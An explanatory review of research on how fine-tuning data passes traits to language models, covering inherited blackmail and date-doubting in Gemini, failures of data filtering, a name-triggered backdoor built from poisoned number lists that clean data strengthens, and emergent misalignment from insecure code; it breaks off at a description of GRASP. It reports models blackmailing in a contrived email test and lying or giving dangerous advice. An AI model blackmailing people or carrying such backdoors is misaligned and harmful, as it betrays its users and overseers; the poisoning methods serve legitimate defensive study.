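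Google DeepMind's team concentrated on SFT because of its findings in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026). The team gave two pretrained Gemini models only the SFT stage and compared them with the finished products. The SFT-only and finished models behaved similarly on tests of refusal, cheating at programming tasks and ethical dilemmas. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other developers' models.

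### Three traits and an exchange of teachers

The study follows three traits that Gemini has after SFT. It expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes Google's models as somewhat famous for this. A judge rated the distress from 0 to 10. Gemini also doubts that the year is 2026. The researchers measured this with 800 requests to summarise documents from that year, counting doubts in the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Finally, it resorts to blackmail in a contrived test where it handles a company's email and can use an affair as leverage.

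To find the source of each trait, the researchers paired the same 10,000 prompts with four sets of responses. They chose the prompts at random from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model without these traits. One set contained Olmo's original responses, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. If a trait appears with one teacher model's responses but not with another's, the prompts alone can't have caused it.

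Blackmail and doubt about the date persisted when the student learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it learned from the Olmo responses. The results with Kimi and GLM also followed the teacher. The match was rough, since students doubted the date less often than their teachers did and blackmailed more often.

Next, the researchers swapped responses on part of the data. For date doubt, they chose the 734 prompts where the Gemini or Olmo response mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose the 540 prompts where either response involved role-play. The same pattern appeared for both traits.

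| Responses on the selected prompts | Responses on all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Almost unchanged |

Changing the responses to 5–7% of the prompts was enough to remove the trait, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect.

A simplified calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose the selected prompts contribute 2 to the log-odds of doubting the date, and all the others together contribute another 2. The total of 4 corresponds to a probability of 98%. Deleting the selected prompts leaves 2, or 88%. If their responses are instead replaced with Olmo's, and these contribute −4, the total is −2 and the probability falls to 12%. Replacement has a larger effect than deletion because it adds evidence against the behaviour as well as removing evidence for it.

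Google DeepMind calls these sets of prompts both sufficient and necessary for the traits, but they are necessary only in a limited sense, since the traits persisted without them. The exchange shows that a few hundred responses can override a trait, but it doesn't show that the trait came from those prompts.

The role-play explanation for blackmail is weaker still, because almost every subset the researchers tried affected it. Blackmail increased when they used Gemini's responses on 89 prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, less than 1% of the data. For date doubt, by contrast, no other subset had more effect than expected.

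Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers moved from Gemini's own SFT prompts to Olmo's, whichever teacher wrote the responses. The pretrained model seemed to matter too, since Olmo's base model showed significantly less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on the same Olmo data.

### A replication with open models

The Google DeepMind experiments depend on a private model, but Arthur Conmy repeated much of the work with public ones in *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026). Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails in nearly every run of the test, wrote responses to 20,000 Olmo prompts. After fine-tuning on them, Nemotron 3 Super, a model from another developer, blackmailed in 25.8% of runs, up from 4.7%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts did not lower the rate, which was then 26.2%. Replacing the responses to those prompts instead with ones from Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely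 blackmails, cut the rate to 8.7%.

The transfer isn't automatic. When Conmy trained the base version of Qwen3.5-9B on Gemma's responses, it blackmailed in at most 1% of runs.

He also studied political censorship, using Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. A classifier found only 4 China-sensitive examples among the 20,000. After training on the data without these examples, the student still denied about 35% of documented facts on subjects such as Tiananmen, compared with about 1% before training. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers from another model reduced the rate to roughly 5%, even though nobody had found the source of the behaviour.

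Some student models inherit less of their teacher's politics than this. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the company CTGT trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found evidence against the worry that Chinese models pass on political ideas.

### Why deleting the examples might fail

The simplest explanation is that mild traces of the trait remain in the filtered data. A filter may catch a response full of despair but miss one that is slightly too apologetic, and the model may generalise from the mild version to the strong one. Conmy tested this with Gemma 3 27B, one of the most distress-prone models. His filter removed the 1,011 of 20,000 responses in which a judge found any negative emotion. A student trained on the remaining responses still had an average distress score of 0.68 out of 10, well above that of a student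 trained on Llama's responses. Combining several passes of the judge removed 1,988 responses but lowered the score only to 0.63. Nearly all the additional responses removed had borderline scores of 1 or 2, so any remaining traces must be too faint for a judge to detect reliably.

Such traces are hard to rule out. If 89 responses can raise the blackmail rate, a filter that misses one example in a hundred might leave enough behind. People also aren't good at anticipating these effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, machine learning researchers read ordinary-looking datasets and predicted which behaviour each would induce. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier model was right in 86%, so a better judge could help.

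Traits can also pass through unrelated data. Anthropic describes experiments on this effect, called subliminal learning, in which a model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls. That happened only when teacher and student shared a base model. Google DeepMind's teacher and student didn't, and Conmy's came from different developers, so subliminal learning is unlikely to explain their results. A related effect called phantom transfer does cross model families, and *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) recounts that it survives paraphrasing of the whole dataset. Conmy suspects that the filters in that research missed subtle associations, such as London with rain, in which case phantom transfer would be another example of mild traces left in the data.

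A more ambitious explanation is that the model infers a persona. It has learned from pretraining to imitate many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning favours whichever kind best fits the responses as a whole. If the writer who fits best also tends to doubt dates, the model will too, even without an example of doubt. In a literal Bayesian version,

P(persona | data) ∝ P(persona) × ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, persona)

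where xᵢ is a prompt and yᵢ its response. Suppose each Gemini response is just 1% more probable under a date-doubting persona than under the alternative. After deletion of the 734 date prompts, the other 9,266 responses still favour the doubting persona by a factor of 1.01⁹²⁶⁶, or about 10⁴⁰. But 734 new responses could cancel that if each were about 13% more probable under the other persona. This would explain why exchange works and deletion doesn't.

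The literal version fits another result less well. When the researchers randomly mixed Gemini and Olmo responses in different proportions, doubt about the date rose smoothly with Gemini's share, whereas odds as extreme as 10⁴⁰ would make the model switch abruptly from one persona to the other. Google DeepMind counts the smooth rise as mild evidence for a persona, because something continuous seems to accumulate with more data. However, the three traits responded differently to the same changes, which is evidence against a single "Gemini-ness" behind them all.

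Conmy ruled out one version of this explanation, in which the student learns to identify itself as Gemma and then imitates descriptions of Gemma's moods in its training data. He deleted every fine-tuning response that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but expressed just as much distress.

The best evidence for something like a persona comes from Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026). They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including a liberal lean, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with several methods, such as an AI judge and estimates of each example's influence on the trained model, then deleted the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked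 no better than deleting examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the top 10% didn't reduce how often the model used such wording.

Training on coding problems alone also produced the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already acquired most of these behaviours in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that included the Tülu 3 data, and that almost any chat-style training brings them out. Filtering SFT data can't remove what the model learned earlier. Filtering was somewhat more effective when they started from a checkpoint saved before mid-training.

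The remaining explanation is that the prompts leave the behaviour unspecified. If no training prompt shows a user repeatedly rejecting the model's answers, the data doesn't determine how the model should react, so it falls back on what it learned in pretraining. This could explain the negative emotion in Google DeepMind's experiments, where the prompts and the pretrained model mattered more than the teacher. But the explanation is incomplete, because the teacher did matter in Conmy's experiments, even with Olmo's prompts. It also can't explain why date doubt and blackmail depended on which teacher answered the prompts. It may, however, help explain why deletion failed. Removing every prompt that involves a date leaves no examples of how to handle dates, so the model has to extrapolate from thousands of other responses by the same teacher.

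### Whether these traits are spurious correlations

Doubting the date isn't a spurious correlation in the strict sense, because the response is wrong even in the training data. If Gemini doubts a correct date in that data, replacing its response with a better one is ordinary relabelling.

Blackmail is a closer fit. Playing a villain is the right response to many role-play prompts, and a model could learn to act dramatically whenever a scenario looks like fiction. It would then treat the job it is given in the blackmail test as a story. However, the test is contrived, so a model that responds to it as fiction may be recognising that. Nobody has identified a cue for negative emotion.

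The persona explanation involves a different kind of correlation, between two features of the responses. A teacher's style occurs together with expressions of doubt about the date, so a student that learns the style may also learn to express doubt. The exchange experiments can't isolate this link, because Olmo's responses differ from Gemini's in both style and expressed doubt. A better test would remove only the doubt from Gemini's responses, which would provide counterexamples in Gemini's style.

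### A shortcut that formed after filtering

Filtering can also fail to remove a spurious correlation in the strict sense. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models to answer multiple-choice questions about short videos of people handling objects. The options might be that someone moved a cup to the left or to the right, so the answer should depend on the video. To remove questions that could be answered from the text alone, they ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on each question three times without the video and discarded those it got right every time. This left 56,922 of 63,526 training questions.

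They filtered the test questions in the same way. The table shows accuracy on the filtered questions and on Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and questions.

| Test | Input | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question | Video and text | 49.1% | 89.6% |
| Same kind of question | Text only | 19.3% | 49.8% |
| Perception Test | Video and text | 61.1% | 61.1% |
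| Perception Test | Text only | 21.3% | 38.3% |

After training, the model could answer half of the questions without seeing the video. This shortcut appeared in the first pass through the data, with as few as 1,000 training questions, and in all seven models that Shin and colleagues tested. On Perception Test, training did not improve the model's answers when it had the video.

The rise in the text-only score somewhat overstates how much the model gained from the shortcut. Guessing would score 25.7% on the first test, but the model started below that because the filter had discarded questions it got right. About 6 of the 30 points therefore only bring the score back to chance. The same is true of an unknown part of the rise on Perception Test.

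The filter failed because it measured what the model could already infer from the text, not what it could learn to infer through training. It was also lenient: if the model answers a question correctly 80% of the time without the video, and its attempts are independent, it has only a 51% chance (0.8³) of answering correctly three times in a row, so about half of such questions would pass the filter. Adversarial filtering of the kind applied to SNLI might have caught more, because it first trains a model on part of the data.

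Shin and colleagues compared several remedies on the filtered data.

| Training | Accuracy with video | Rise in text-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 89.6% | 30.5 points |
| Options reshuffled on every pass | 89.4% | 30.2 |
| LMH, which learns less from questions the text gives away | 83.4% | 13.3 |
| mDPO, which penalises answers that stay likely without the video | 87.0% | 26.1 |
| VETO | 89.2% | 6.0 |

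VETO is their own method. It runs 400 held-out questions through the original model without the video and records the internal activations at each layer. It then finds the few directions, about 250 of 3,584, that account for 95% of the activations' energy. If the columns of U are these directions, then after every training step the method replaces the LoRA update ΔW with

ΔW(I − UUᵀ)

This removes the part of the update that would change how the model responds along those directions. The remaining 6-point rise only brings text-only accuracy back to chance. On Perception Test, accuracy with the video rose to 64.3%.

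VETO doesn't need a description of the shortcut, but it needs an input that contains only the misleading part. It is easy to remove a video and leave only the text, but nobody can give a model the tone of a prompt without the rest of the prompt. VETO also blocks any legitimate new use of the text along the same directions.

### Where filtering has worked

Filters do much better when the bad examples are a distinct group. As a check on their methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. A model trained on this mix gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects 18.7% of the time. An AI judge picked out 5,837 of the financial examples, and removing them cut the rate to zero. Deleting 6,000 examples at random lowered it only to 13.9%. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that filtering out the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced such behaviour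 in every setting it tested.

Filtering achieves less when all the examples are bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3 on 5,900 pieces of harmful career advice, and 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples reduced this to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The examples therefore differ in their effects, but even the less influential ones were enough to cause misalignment.

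Refusal was the only ordinary behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter out. It didn't appear after training on coding problems alone, and it returned when they added back the examples their methods had flagged. Refusals may be easier to remove because they are concentrated in recognisable examples. This is consistent with *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which planted traits in training data and found that, for broad, diffuse traits, filtering out individual tokens was less reliable than changing the training itself. *Gemma Gets Help* reports that consistency training reduced distress in Gemma without making the model less capable.

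The clearest success on data that researchers had not planted comes from preference training. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri found that OLMo 2 7B became more willing to answer harmful requests after DPO, but only if the request included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". They calculated how the model's activations differed between compliant and refusing responses, then searched the 378,000 preference pairs for similar differences. In many of the top matches, the chosen response complied with a harmful request that had many constraints, while the rejected response refused it.

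Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful answers by 63%, without worsening results on tests of mathematics, instruction following or needless refusal. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs cut harmful answers by 78%, but slightly lowered mathematics scores. As with the exchanged responses in SFT, training against the behaviour reduced it more than removing the examples that encouraged it. Twenty models had written the responses in this dataset, and leaving out responses from the four most problematic models reduced harmful answers by 84%.

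## Clean contrasting examples that strengthen a hidden association

In data poisoning, someone plants training examples that teach a model an unwanted behaviour, such as a backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned examples that taught a model almost nothing by themselves created a backdoor once the training set also contained clean examples. Developers tend to assume that the harmless-looking examples left after filtering at worst do nothing, and research on data poisoning has mostly supported that assumption. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that as few as 250 malicious documents can create a backdoor however much other data a model trains on, which would mean that clean data makes no difference.

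### Number lists that teach German

Like the owl experiment, the main experiment uses subliminal learning. To make the poisoned examples, Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to respond only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only responses that were plain lists of five to ten integers, so no training example contained a German word. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

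The student was the original Qwen3-8B. After training, it answered ten conversational questions, such as "Tell me a short story", for Michael, for four other names and with no name given. A student trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. A student trained on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered in German 72.0% of the time for Michael and never in the other cases. For Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, the rate for Michael rose from 0% to 98.7%.

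The researchers also kept the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate was 0% with no poisoned lists, 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and 0% again when all of them were. A second set of runs showed the same rise and fall but reached only 36.7% at the 30% mixture, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

Adding clean lists also lengthens training, because each run makes ten passes through its data. To check whether this explained the result, Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took. The student still never answered in German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and 7,820 steps, the rate of German answers never exceeded 4.0% and was about as high for two unfamiliar names as for Michael. They did not repeat this control for the mixtures in between.

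The name was essential. When the researchers deleted all names from the training data in nine versions of the experiment, the rate fell to 0% in all nine, including those where it had been above 90%.

### Bird names and handwritten digits

Subliminal learning is odd, so a result that depended on it might matter little for ordinary fine-tuning. The bird-name experiment doesn't involve a teacher. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4.1 adopted a 19th-century persona after fine-tuning on obsolete bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), while smaller open models were much less affected. Clarke and colleagues put the name Michael before each request answered with an obsolete name. Their clean examples were requests from James or Alice, answered with names from the same book that are still in use.

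Fine-tuned on 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%. For Michael only, the model might write about modern politics or energy as if it were 150 years earlier.

The AI judge that produced these percentages was lenient. A person checked 220 of Gemma's answers that the judge had counted and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. Many of the others contained scattered archaic fragments. The true rates are therefore probably lower, though the archaic language appeared only in answers to Michael.

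The control for training length is also less direct here. Gemma showed the persona 77.3% of the time after training on 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples, but 7.7% of the time after the same number of steps on 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean examples. Long training alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, but the control also had fewer poisoned examples. Training sets fixed at 5,000 examples provide better evidence. The average rate was at most 4.9% when 60% or more of the examples were poisoned, while the average for Qwen3-8B was between 39.4% and 61.2% when 2% to 15% were poisoned.

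The third experiment used a small image classifier and handwritten digits. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. Clarke and colleagues tested the network on 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s from the test set with the patch added. After training with 500 poisoned digits, the network classified 9.8% of these patched test images as 7s. When the training set also included 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4, it classified 60.5% as 7s. Longer training can't be the cause, because every run took 1,500 steps. With the clean digits added, the network trained on each poisoned digit about 8 times instead of 38.

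When trained without the clean digits, the network in this experiment classified 83.5% of *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 as 7s. Both "a patch means 7" and "a digit below 5 means 7" fit that training data, and the network had mostly learned the second rule. The clean digits contradicted that rule and left the patch as the only explanation for the wrong labels.

### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain their results with a ridge regression, a linear model whose training penalises large coefficients. It has two input features, one for the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and one for the trigger. Every poisoned example has both features, so either could account for the trait. Let b₁ be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task and b₂ the part that it attributes to the trigger. If the full trait has size θ, training in effect minimises

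n_p(θ − b₁ − b₂)² + (a + q·n_c)b₁² + c·b₂²

The symbols have these meanings:

- **n_p** and **n_c** are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- **q** measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger.
- **a** is the penalty for attributing the trait to the task, expressed as a number of examples that contain the task but not the trait.
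- **c** is the same penalty for the trigger, expressed as a number of examples that contain the trigger but not the trait.

The first term is small if the two parts add up to the trait. The other terms determine how the model divides the trait between them. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because a name is a minor feature of the prompt compared with the kind of task and the format of the answer. A strong feature needs only a small coefficient to produce a given effect, so its penalty is smaller.

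A clean example contains the task without the trait, which makes attributing the trait to the task more costly. That is why q·n_c appears beside a. At the minimum, b₁ and b₂ are in the ratio c to a + q·n_c, and the fraction of the trait that goes to the trigger is

L = b₂/θ = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones,

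L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

About 96% of the trait goes to the task. None of that is visible when the student answers ordinary questions, because they don't ask it to continue a list. With 100,000 clean examples and q = 1, the last term in the denominator falls from 30 to 0.015, and

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

The table gives L for other amounts of clean data, always with 5,000 poisoned examples.

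| Clean examples | Same task (q = 1) | Loosely related (q = 0.1) | Unrelated (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

Clean data can't raise L above 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 with 5,000 poisoned examples but only 0.25 with 500. The regression assumes only that German answers become more frequent as L rises, not that L equals their percentage, so it is a coincidence that 0.76 is close to the observed 72%.

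Measurements of two students' internal activations support this explanation. The instruction to answer in German shifts Qwen3-8B's activations by about 736 units in a particular direction. A student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists had shifted in that direction for everyone, by 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names. A student trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones had shifted by 600 units for Michael and close to zero for other names. The poisoned lists had therefore also affected the first student, but too weakly and too generally to change its answers.

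### What the formula leaves out

According to the formula, poisoned data alone should never have much effect, since L cannot exceed a/(a + c) without clean examples. This held for Qwen3-8B up to 100,000 poisoned lists. But Gemma began to answer Michael in German after about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones, and with 200,000 it did so every time. Clean data was necessary only for intermediate amounts of poison.

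The formula also omits batch size, the number of examples a model processes in each training step. Here it was 128, so 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones averaged fewer than one per batch. With batches of 64 or smaller, the same mixture had no effect. Adding clean data can then dilute the poison. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24%, but with 200,000 clean ones they were 0% and 2%.

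The optimiser, which turns each correction into a change in the weights, also matters. All the German results came from training with AdamW, which scales the correction separately for each weight. When Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma with plain gradient descent instead, it never learned to answer in German, though they acknowledge that these runs may have trained it too little. Training all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter also produced German answers, but they later disappeared in six of nine runs.

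### Which clean data mattered

The clean data had the most effect when it closely matched the poisoned data. In one comparison, the student trained on 10,000 poisoned number lists and 20,000 other examples. It answered Michael in German 33.6% of the time when the other examples were clean number lists, and never when they were general prompts from Alpaca. Splitting the 20,000 evenly between the two weakened the effect without preventing it, with a rate of 28.4% or 10.4% depending on who had written the answers to the Alpaca prompts.

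Gemma still answered Michael in German, though less often, when Clarke and colleagues replaced its clean completions with lists of random integers in the right format. It did so at rates of up to 38–46%, compared with 88–98% when the original model had written the lists.

The bird experiment compares degrees of similarity within one task. Each training set had 200 poisoned and 4,800 clean examples, except the sets with general instructions, which varied in size.

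| Clean examples | Qwen3-8B, 19th-century persona for Michael | Gemma-3-4b-it |
|---|---|---|
| The same birds under their modern names | 60.1% | 74.3% |
| Other birds from Audubon's book, with names still in use | 39.8% | 32.0% |
| Other modern bird names | 41.0% | 45.7% |
| General instructions | At most 0.5% | At most 0.5% |

The same birds under modern names make the closest contrast, since only the name's age changes. The original list of modern names contained five wrong species. When the researchers corrected them, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 60.1% to 77.5%. There were only five or six runs of each kind, so the increase may be due to chance, but it fits the explanation that better clean data makes a better contrast and so strengthens the backdoor.

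General instruction data did strengthen the backdoor somewhat in an experiment with examples of cheating at tasks, but it increased misaligned answers much less than closely matched data did. The cheating examples came from varied short tasks, such as writing a poem or a function, and Alpaca, the general instruction dataset, contains many similar tasks.

Similarly, in safety training, harmless prompts were best at preventing needless refusals when they closely resembled the harmful ones. In both cases, the two kinds of example differ mainly in the feature that determines the response. In safety training, that feature is the harmfulness of the request, which developers want the model to use, while in the German experiment it is a user's name.

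### Which of two confounded features a model learns

The regression assumes that the task is a stronger feature than the trigger. For other pairs of features, it isn't obvious in advance which one a model will use when the data supports both equally.

The amount of pretraining data strongly affects which of two correlated features a model learns during fine-tuning. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa models to classify sentences by a grammatical feature that always occurred together with a superficial one. For instance, the sentences whose main verb ended in "-ing" might also be the only ones that contained "the". Most models could learn either feature when it was the only one available. When both predicted the label, models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the superficial feature. The public version of RoBERTa,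 pretrained on about 30 billion words, followed the grammatical one more often, though not consistently.

A few counterexamples could reverse the preference, and models with more pretraining needed fewer of them. The model pretrained on a billion words began to favour grammar when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training examples separated the two features. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%. This agrees with a 2021 finding by Lovering and colleagues, summarised in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), that a feature's influence can be predicted from how easily the model can extract it after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gives for it.

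More recent experiments with Qwen3-1.7B reduce these preferences to one number per feature, its *feature strength*. They cover 37 features, such as whether a passage is in Spanish or English and whether it contains code. In a typical test, the model learns to separate Spanish code from English prose, then classifies Spanish prose and English code. Here it sorted the new passages by language. For any two features A and B, the model's preference for A over B, measured as a difference in log-odds, is roughly

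preference for A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

where s_A and s_B are the two strengths. Chess ratings work in a similar way, predicting the result of a match from the difference between two players' ratings. Strengths fitted to all the other pairs predicted the winner of a new pair 92.4% of the time.

Features that run through a whole passage, such as its language, were among the strongest. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest, so a model trained on data in which lies are also emotional may learn to detect emotion instead of lying. When two features were about equally strong, the outcome was unstable, and around 40% of training runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label.

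Counterexamples helped less as the difference in strength between the two features grew. In one test, the training data included three of the four combinations, and the label followed the weaker feature wherever the two disagreed. The model then classified the fourth combination by the weaker feature for 69% of pairs, but it usually failed to do so if its original preference exceeded about 12.7 in log-odds (roughly 330,000 to 1). Three combinations still allow a rule like "code or Spanish", the same problem the first section's example had before it included formal chats.

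Naming the intended feature in the training prompt also made fine-tuned models rely on it more in most cases, much as stating the intended rule helped in the arithmetic experiment with two possible rules. These results are preliminary. Language models wrote and labelled the passages, and most of the experiments used one small model to classify text, whereas a chat model has to write whole responses.

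Feature strength could explain the German experiment if a user's name is a weak feature and the number task is a strong one. But in the film-review experiment, a single date token controlled nearly every prediction, even though nobody had added clean data to strengthen its effect. Unlike the poisoned lists, where the name was always Michael, the film reviews already contained a contrast, because the class without the date served the same purpose as the clean lists.

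### Contrast with and without the cue

More varied data can therefore strengthen or weaken an unwanted association. A developer who finds a bad behaviour linked to a cue could add three kinds of examples, which have different effects.

| Cue in the added examples | Behaviour in the added examples | What the examples teach |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | The task alone doesn't call for the behaviour, so the cue may |
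| Absent | Present | The behaviour doesn't need the cue |
| Present | Absent | The cue alone doesn't call for the behaviour |

Clarke and colleagues added the first kind. The casual requests for code in the first section's example were of the second kind, which is useful when the behaviour is good and the model shows it too narrowly. If the behaviour is bad, the second kind would spread it, so the third kind is the remaining option. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested the third kind with a prompt that explicitly requests an unwanted behaviour. When they replaced some of the bad responses to that prompt with good ones, the behaviour became less frequent, roughly in proportion to the share replaced.

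The first kind is the easiest to add by accident because it looks like ordinary good data to anyone who doesn't know the cue. Tülu 3's mathematics data, where LaTeX became a cue for sympy, may be an example. If the sets with almost no LaTeX also had little sympy, they would have taught the model that mathematics alone doesn't call for sympy, leaving LaTeX as the better predictor. Nobody has tested this by retraining the model without those sets.

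Clarke and colleagues suggest that the same thing could happen when developers train one student on the outputs of several specialised teachers. If only the medical teacher had a bad habit, the other teachers' responses would serve as clean data, and the student might show the habit only on medical questions. They propose removing or standardising the templates and tags that identify each source before combining the data, but they have not tested this, and it wouldn't remove cues such as the subject of the question.

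It isn't known how often this happens in practice. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), the researchers' summary of their work, describes it as a demonstration in small models with datasets they constructed. The language models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and most of the experiments used the name Michael as the trigger. The researchers didn't test similar names, such as Michelle, so it isn't clear how precisely the models had learned the cue.

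Even so, the German experiment exposes a weakness in the common practice of auditing data by training a model on a suspicious subset and seeing what it learns. The 5,000 poisoned lists and the 100,000 clean ones would each have passed that test. A better test would be to train on the suspicious subset together with closely matched clean examples, then compare the model's answers with and without each feature that distinguishes the two sets.

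## Narrow fine-tuning data that changes a model's behaviour everywhere

In the bird-name experiments, examples on one narrow subject changed how a model wrote about unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more alarming case in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the responses didn't mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

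Two control datasets suggest that the flaws alone weren't responsible. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure coding. Models trained on either dataset showed no broad misalignment.

### The curator's specification as a common cause

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues interpret this as a spurious correlation that the curators created. By their account, the instructions for generating the data asked for hidden, subtle flaws, as if from a malicious programmer. That specification C determined both the task T, writing vulnerable code, and a persona S, someone who conceals harm from the user:

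T ← C → S

Every example contains both, so the data can't show which one the model should learn. To explain why the persona spreads to other subjects, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues write the model's response y to a prompt x as a mixture over personas p:

P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) P(p | x)

Before fine-tuning, the probability of a persona p, P(p | x), depends on the prompt x, so a child's question might make a teacher persona more likely. Fine-tuning on examples that all share one persona makes that persona more likely for every prompt. If that persona always gave harmful answers, and its probability for questions about money rose from 0.1% to 20%, a fifth of the answers about money would be harmful, even though no training example mentioned money.

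They wrongly describe the teaching-purpose control as a change in the specification behind the code. The two datasets contain the same responses and differ only in the users' messages, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditional misalignment*. The model therefore has to infer the persona from the request and the response together, not only from how the code was produced. A flaw in the code suggests malice unless the user asked for it, in which case it suggests a helpful teacher.

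The training examples don't have to be harmful to cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning on answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Popular tastes didn't have this effect. The researchers suggest that the model perceives malign intent in the odd answers anyway, which would require a much broader idea of a malicious persona.

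### Other explanations

Nadaf contrasts this kind of account, in which the model infers what sort of author wrote the data, with one based on accumulation. In the second, training changes whichever weights help with the narrow task, and some of these also happen to control other behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's safety alignment, but erosion alone doesn't explain why the teaching version, with the same flawed code, did so much less damage.

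To look for a persona that existed before fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical responses after a system prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. For each of four unrelated subjects, the differences in the model's activations defined a few directions, and these sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Adding them to the activations of the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random vector did not. This favours the inference account, because the model already had a general representation of a reckless speaker that fine-tuning could strengthen.

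However, the same study weakens the evidence from the teaching-purpose control. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those fine-tuned on the teaching version. In the first training step, the malicious version pushed the model slightly harder toward misaligned answers, but harmless chat data pushed it even harder by the same measure. The control may therefore separate the two explanations on some models but not others.

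The effect also depends on the training method. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned when the researchers used LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights on the same data. Some conclusions about remedies may therefore apply only to LoRA.

### How GRASP finds and blocks a direction

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a remedy called GRASP, which doesn't require anyone to describe the unwanted persona. It trains the model twice:

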